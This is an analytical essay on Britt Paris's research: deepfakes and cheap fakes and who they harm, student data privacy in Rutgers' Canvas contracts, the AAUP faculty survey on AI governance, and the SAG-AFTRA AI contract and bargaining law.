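Paris and Donovan conclude that remedies must be social as well as technical, and that the groups most at risk should have a say in them. "The panic around deepfakes justifies quick technical solutions that don't address structural inequality", Paris said when the report came out. She feared that AI detection would give private companies more data and power. The Pelosi case supports her argument, because the video spread even though it was detected within hours. The social remedy is less clear. Chesney and colleagues made a more specific proposal, which is modest but which a company could adopt immediately. Before watching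 a video, viewers would have to acknowledge a full-screen notice that the platform had found it to be altered.

### Who is harmed

Paris argued in an opinion piece, *The deeper danger of deepfakes* (2019), that the discussion of deepfakes focused too much on politicians. She wrote that people already used faked images against women, people of colour and critics of the powerful, and that reporters paid less attention because the targets weren't important enough.

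Paris (2021) returned to the subject in *Configuring Fakes* with a larger collection, comparing more than 200 examples from 2016 to 2021, some made with AI and some with simple tools. The article examines how people made and spread false images of others and what harm resulted. Its main concerns include harassment, loss of privacy and silencing, all of which Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, experienced. In 2018, after she had criticised the governing party, people circulated a pornographic deepfake of her, then her phone number, and she largely stopped posting online for a time.

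Paris told the Philadelphia audience that pornographic deepfakes have two victims, the woman whose face the maker takes and the performer whose body appears under it. Neither has agreed to the result, and suing is harder because the face and body belong to different people.

A collection like this can show what kinds of harm occur and how they happen, but not how common each kind is, because the cases that reach a researcher are likely to be ones that somebody reported or wrote about. For the pornographic deepfakes, though, there is supporting evidence from outside the collection. *The tensions of deepfakes* (Jacobsen and Simpson, 2023) cites a finding that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography.

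Jacobsen and Simpson agree with Paris that software can't solve the problem and that people used images to control women long before AI. But they also see a break with the past, because someone who wanted to post "revenge porn" once needed a real intimate picture and now needs only enough photographs of a face. This is an awkward point for a report whose web page calls deepfakes "no new threat to democracy". That may be defensible for elections, but the women in Paris's own cases faced abuse that had become much easier to commit.

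### Do simple fakes still matter?

The best test of the claim about simple methods is an experiment with 2,085 people. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed participants invented scandals about an innocent politician involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation and cost votes, at least in what people said they intended to do, and it made no difference whether the maker had used AI. Text-only versions didn't do the same damage. (Dan had written an article with Paris and Donovan in 2021, so this wasn't a test by a stranger, but the sample is large and the result is clear.)

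Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. This supports a remedy that doesn't depend on detection software alone, but it still relies on established experts, and Paris and Donovan wanted to spread those experts' power more widely.

An experiment can't measure which sort of fake is more common outside the laboratory. Simple fakes were clearly more common in 2020. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites NPR's reporting that they worked well enough to keep deepfakes largely out of that year's presidential election. They were probably still more common in 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found generative AI in only about 6% of the roughly 1,000 pieces of election misinformation it had catalogued, although the rest included plain text as well as edited video.

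*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 political deepfakes from the same election. More than three-quarters weren't meant to look real. For example, supporters portrayed their candidate as a superhero or the opponent as a villain. Realistic attacks made up 11.6%, and makers who used the newer tools were no more likely to produce them than makers who used traditional editing. That last result fits Paris's argument, but about eight videos (11.6% of 70) are too few to rule out a real difference.

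All of these figures are also old, given how fast the technology changes. Video generators have improved so much since 2024 that AI-made fakes may now outnumber simpler ones. Any count also depends heavily on what the people counting include. A database of deepfakes, for example, misses real footage with a false caption, and nobody knows how much of that exists.

### When convincing fakes are cheap

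Paris and Donovan's spectrum links the technique behind a fake to how accessible that technique is. In 2019 a convincing deepfake took skill and computing power, so "deep" and "cheap" were nearly opposites. In 2026 anyone with a phone can type a description into an app and get a realistic clip in minutes, often for free. That clip is a deepfake by technique, so the difference in cost between deep and cheap fakes has largely disappeared.

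The difference in technique still matters to anyone who has to check a video. If somebody has slowed or relabelled real footage, a checker can search for the original and compare the two. A wholly synthetic clip has no original, so the checker has to look for signs of the software, which get fainter with each generation of it, or trace the file back to whoever first posted it. Paris was already tracing videos in 2018, when she reconstructed how a clip of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta had passed from C-SPAN through a conservative site and an Infowars editor to the White House press secretary. In that talk she also asked what a video's maker intended and what effect it had. Those questions don't depend on the price of software either, and may well remain useful after the term that made her known falls out of use.

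In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a civil case after deciding that a video of a witness's testimony was probably a deepfake, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). The witness's face barely moved and the picture had glitches. Sandra Ristovska, who studies video evidence at the university, says American courts lack clear guidelines for video of any kind, and she expects more such cases. Better software will remove the glitches, but a judge can still order the witness to come to court and answer questions.

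## Who decides how technology is used in education, libraries and workplaces

Paris and Donovan wanted the people most at risk from faked video to have a say in the remedies. In her work on universities and employers, Paris likewise wants people to have a say over the software they must use to teach, study or do their jobs, including decisions about buying it, using it and getting rid of it.

Students can consent to a technology without having control over it. A student who ticks a box to let a company store her essays has consented only for herself, and to terms that somebody else wrote. If the course is compulsory and she has to tick the box to take it, she can't realistically refuse. Even if she could, the university would still have its contract and the company would still have her classmates' data. Paris found that students at Rutgers weren't asked for their consent.

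### Student data at Rutgers

In 2018 Rutgers moved its courses from Sakai, a free system with a community of developers, to Canvas, which the company Instructure sells. Both are learning management systems, websites where students find the syllabus, hand in work and see their grades. Paris worked with Rebecca Reynolds, who studies learning technologies, and Catherine McGowan, a doctoral student, to find out what the university had agreed to.

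They used New Jersey's public records law to obtain contracts and payment records, and read them alongside ten vendors' terms of service, privacy statements and data management plans. They first wrote up the findings in a report for the faculty union, then described them in an April 2021 article in The Nation, *Platforms Like Canvas Play Fast and Loose With Students’ Data*. The academic version, *Sins of omission* (Paris, Reynolds and McGowan, 2022), covers seven platforms.

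The documents were vague about what the companies did with data, how long they could keep doing it, and who could reuse lectures and student work. Vendors disclaimed liability for privacy breaches. Some of the software collected deleted keystrokes, face scans and scans of students' knuckles.

Much of this sharing depends on an exception in the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. A university normally needs written consent before it gives outsiders personal information from those records. McGowan, Paris and Reynolds explain the "school official exception" in AAUP's *Educational Technology and the Entrenchment of “Business as Usual”*. A company can receive records without consent if it meets four conditions:

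- It does work that the university's own employees would otherwise do.
- It meets the university's published criteria for a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The university directly controls how it uses and keeps them.
- It uses them only for authorised purposes and doesn't pass them on without permission.

Some exception like this is probably necessary, since a university would struggle to run a shared course site if every student could veto the company that hosts it. But "authorised purposes" can cover almost anything, and the researchers concluded that Rutgers never verified that the companies complied. FERPA also doesn't protect data without names attached, even though a company may be able to identify the students.

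The study's main weakness is that contracts show only what a company is permitted to do. The researchers had little direct evidence of misuse, apart from anonymous reports of part-time instructors who suspected programme directors of monitoring them through Canvas. But other evidence makes the worry reasonable. *The case of Canvas* (2020), an independent study, concluded that universities were poorly equipped to protect students and faculty from data harvesting. Hackers later broke into Canvas, and the messages at risk could include medical details and allegations of sexual assault, according to 404 Media's *'The Biggest Student Data Privacy Disaster in History'*.

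The researchers were less fair about cost. They stressed that Rutgers was paying hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to replace free software, but free software also needs people to run it, and their own account notes that vendors now handle upgrades and support that university staff used to provide. One professor they interviewed had avoided Canvas for years by using email and file-transfer sites, then gave in when the pandemic moved all teaching online. The Nation article presents this as coercion. The professor did object to the terms, but also wanted the forums and chats that Canvas provided and could no longer manage without a shared system.

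Paris and her colleagues recommended opt-in consent and independent boards that would scrutinise contracts adversarially. The boards are the more promising idea because they could employ someone to find out what a system collects. Students who don't know this can't give meaningful consent, and Dowell and Greenhalgh (2025) surveyed nearly 600 undergraduates about Canvas's data collection because they suspected that students might not fully understand their relationship with it.

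### Public libraries and misinformation

The three researchers also complained that Rutgers had cut its libraries' budget and laid off library staff while spending over a million dollars on Canvas and a related partnership. They saw librarians as people who could already help with privacy. Hundreds of people at the university had signed a petition to restore the libraries' funding.

Paris had meanwhile been studying libraries outside the university, using her small 2020 grant and employing two master's students as research assistants. In *We Want to Do More, But…*, Paris, Carmien and Marshall (2022) examined how New Jersey's public libraries approached misinformation, and the title suggests that unwilling staff were not the main problem. Public libraries have limited control over misinformation anyway, because librarians can teach visitors to check a claim but cannot control how Facebook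 ranks the posts that spread it.

### The AAUP survey

Paris examined the question of control nationally as chair of the AAUP's committee on AI. In December 2024 the committee invited 5,000 randomly chosen active AAUP members to complete an online survey. About 500 members from nearly 200 campuses replied within two weeks. The committee's 14 members included Reynolds, Sarah Myers West and Emma May, then a doctoral student at Rutgers.

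The main figures in the report, which the AAUP published in July 2025, were:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Administrators lead decisions and initiatives on AI | 71% |
| They must use educational technology such as Canvas | 81% |
| They must use AI | 15% |
| AI has made job enthusiasm at least somewhat worse | 76% |
| AI has made student success at least somewhat worse | 69% |
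| AI has made the teaching environment at least somewhat worse | 62% |
| AI has made academic freedom at least somewhat worse | 40% |

The committee thought the gap between 81% and 15% meant that many people were using AI without realising it, because Canvas and Google's software include predictive features. That is plausible if those features count as AI. In a blog post that month, Paris and Weinberg, writing with May, described the 81% as people who "lacked control" over educational technology, which isn't quite what respondents had reported. An instructor may have to use a system she helped to choose, so the 71% figure is better evidence about control.

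The same report later gives lower figures of 38% for job enthusiasm and 20% for academic freedom. These may count only people who gave a stronger answer, but the committee doesn't explain the difference.

The low reply rate is a bigger problem. If the survey had invited only 500 people, chosen at random, and all had replied, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But about 4,500 of the 5,000 members invited did not reply, and people who were angry about AI were probably more likely to do so. The 71% who said administrators were in charge come to about 355 people, or 7% of those invited. The true figure among the 5,000 could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the members who didn't reply agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

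AAUP members also differ from other faculty because they chose to join an organisation that defends faculty power. The committee acknowledged that its results might not represent the membership or the academic workforce. The results do show that similar complaints exist on many campuses. I trust the answers about who makes decisions more than those about student success, because an instructor can often see who announced an AI programme but can't easily tell how it affected learning.

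A later survey suggests that the pessimism isn't limited to the AAUP. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* found in late 2025 that 62% of 1,057 faculty members expected generative AI to worsen student learning over the next five years, though 61% also thought it could enhance or customise learning. This sample wasn't representative either.

A quarter of respondents to the AAUP's survey were already using AI for service, administration and teaching, including for letters of recommendation and internal memos, which the committee blamed on overwork.

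### A committee that could cancel contracts

The AAUP committee's main proposal was an oversight body on each campus. Faculty, staff and students would elect its members separately. The body would see every stage of a purchase, press for an assessment of the likely effects before the university signed, and keep checking where the data went. The university would pay for these checks.

Most universities already have advisory committees, but this one could enforce its findings, for example through an agreement that the university would cancel any contract the committee found "harmful or unhelpful". It could also prohibit or restrict technology that significantly increased people's workloads. Unions would try to write these powers into their labor contracts, and campuses without bargaining rights would work through an academic senate.

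The proposal extends shared governance, the principle that faculty take part in running a university. A 1966 AAUP statement gives faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum and teaching methods. Course software affects both, so the extension makes sense there, though it is harder to justify for a payroll system.

One objection is that faculty might block a tool that students wanted in order to protect teaching jobs. Student members would help only if they had enough votes, and the committee didn't propose how to divide the seats. A university would also need to agree on what counts as "unhelpful" before it gave anyone the power to cancel a contract.

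### Whether educational technology improves learning

The AAUP committee nearly settled that question in advance when it wrote that technological interventions, especially standard products for every situation, "do not improve student, faculty, institutional, or research outcomes". It cited two works in support, neither of which tests whether students learn more: *Sins of omission* and an article by committee member Kyle Jones that proposes a way to obtain students' consent.

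The claim is also stronger than what Paris had written with McGowan and Reynolds in their AAUP magazine article. They accepted that small systems, designed for one subject and tested with one group of students, could bring real gains, but they objected that the big vendors sell products that are much less carefully tested.

Later evidence is closer to the magazine article. In an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. The chatbot's design can matter a lot, since a version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

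The committee's claim was too broad, but the committee was right to ask for evidence before a purchase. Two versions of one chatbot had quite different effects, so a university can't assume that a particular product will work for its students.

### The actors' strike and "common sense"

Paris has also written about technology in other workplaces. In April 2020 she warned in the New Jersey Star-Ledger that a free anxiety app for state employees might "not be so free, or good, after all". She and May studied the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to examine what workers with a strong union can do about such technology.

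SAG-AFTRA members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and ratified a new contract that December. May led the study, co-authored with Paris and Serita Sargent and published in the journal Big Data & Society in March 2026. They compared the language of union messages, official documents and news coverage, according to Rutgers University's *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*.

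May and Paris were looking for what the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called "common sense", widely held beliefs that make existing power seem natural. In this case the belief was that AI is coming to every workplace whatever anyone does. They placed responses to it on a scale from engagement to disengagement. At the engagement end, a union works with AI as it is and negotiates the terms. At the disengagement end, a union rejects the belief and pushes for technology that serves people or that they hold in common.

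The contract leans towards engagement. Extracts in the blog post *Hegemonic Power, Synthetic Humans, and the SAG-AFTRA-AI Manifesto* (2026) set out its main categories. A digital replica reproduces a real actor's voice or likeness. The studio may make one by scanning the actor during a job or without the actor taking part, and the rules on consent and pay depend on which method it uses. A synthetic performer is an AI creation that doesn't resemble any recognisable actor. Before using one in place of a human, the studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

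These protections have gaps. For example, a studio doesn't need consent for an independently created replica in a satire, a docudrama or a biographical work. When a studio has to bargain over a synthetic performer, it doesn't have to accept the union's demands. Schuhrke (2024), in *Lights, Camera, Collective Action*, listed "some protections" on AI among the gains of the three-year contract, alongside higher pay and better streaming residuals.

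Paris argues that the sense of inevitability "puts labor in a weaker position to address AI than is necessary". May and Paris's method can show that union documents used the language of inevitability, but not that different language would have won a better deal. The union also had a reasonable answer in its guide to the contract, which pointed out that, without the clause on synthetic performers, nothing would have stopped studios from using them without anyone's consent.

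### Mandatory and permissive bargaining

How much a union can do about AI depends partly on whether American labour law treats the issue as a mandatory or a permissive subject of bargaining. Pay, hours and working conditions are mandatory subjects. If a union raises one, a private employer must negotiate in good faith and generally can't impose a change before the talks reach deadlock. Workers may also strike over it. Either side may raise a permissive subject, but the other may decline to discuss it, and neither may hold up a contract over it.

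AI is hard to place in these categories. Replacing an actor with AI clearly affects jobs, but an employer can describe buying the software as a business decision that belongs to management. May and Paris say this ambiguity constrains unions. According to Rutgers University, they want the law to define AI and technology "more broadly as permissive subjects of bargaining" so that workers have more say.

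Taken literally, that would achieve little, because an employer could refuse to discuss a permissive subject. Giving workers more say would require making AI a mandatory subject, which may be what they meant. The 2023 contract already does something similar for synthetic performers by obliging studios to bargain over them.

The wording would work even less well at Rutgers because it is a public university, so state law governs its negotiations with the faculty union. New Jersey's supreme court ruled in 1978 that every subject is either one that public employers such as school boards must negotiate or one they can't, with no permissive category.

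### AI companies and inevitability

Paris has been critical of AI companies since before ChatGPT. In 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but at first held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it. Paris told the journalist Karen Hao, in a 2020 MIT Technology Review report listed in her CV (Paris, 2022), that the company seemed to be capitalising on panic about AI. She had a similar worry about the panic over deepfakes.

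Paris's language was stronger by July 2025, when she and Weinberg called AI a marketing term in their blog post and wrote that the way "oligarchs" owned and used it had made it "a weapon against the public good". They wanted campus committees with the power to refuse a purchase, and said that whether a professor used Microsoft's Copilot to get through email was not the issue.

That month Paris also said that AI in higher education was "barely even functional" and that technology companies saw the sector as "a cash cow to exploit", in AAUP's *New Report Calls for Faculty Control in AI Decisions*. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which a quarter of respondents were using AI for routine work, and the models have improved a great deal since. Her argument also doesn't depend on it, because employers have more reason to replace people with AI if it works well, which gives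 those people more reason to want a say.

Paris also argues that AI is not inevitable. She is unlikely to be right if she means that AI might stop improving, since no campus or union can stop that, but its progress doesn't oblige every university to buy a particular product or accept a vendor's terms. Rutgers began using ProctorTrack, which monitors online exams with facial recognition, in 2015, at first without a contract. It turned the software off in 2020, but only after hackers had breached the system, and it still had not answered the objections that students and faculty had raised about surveillance.
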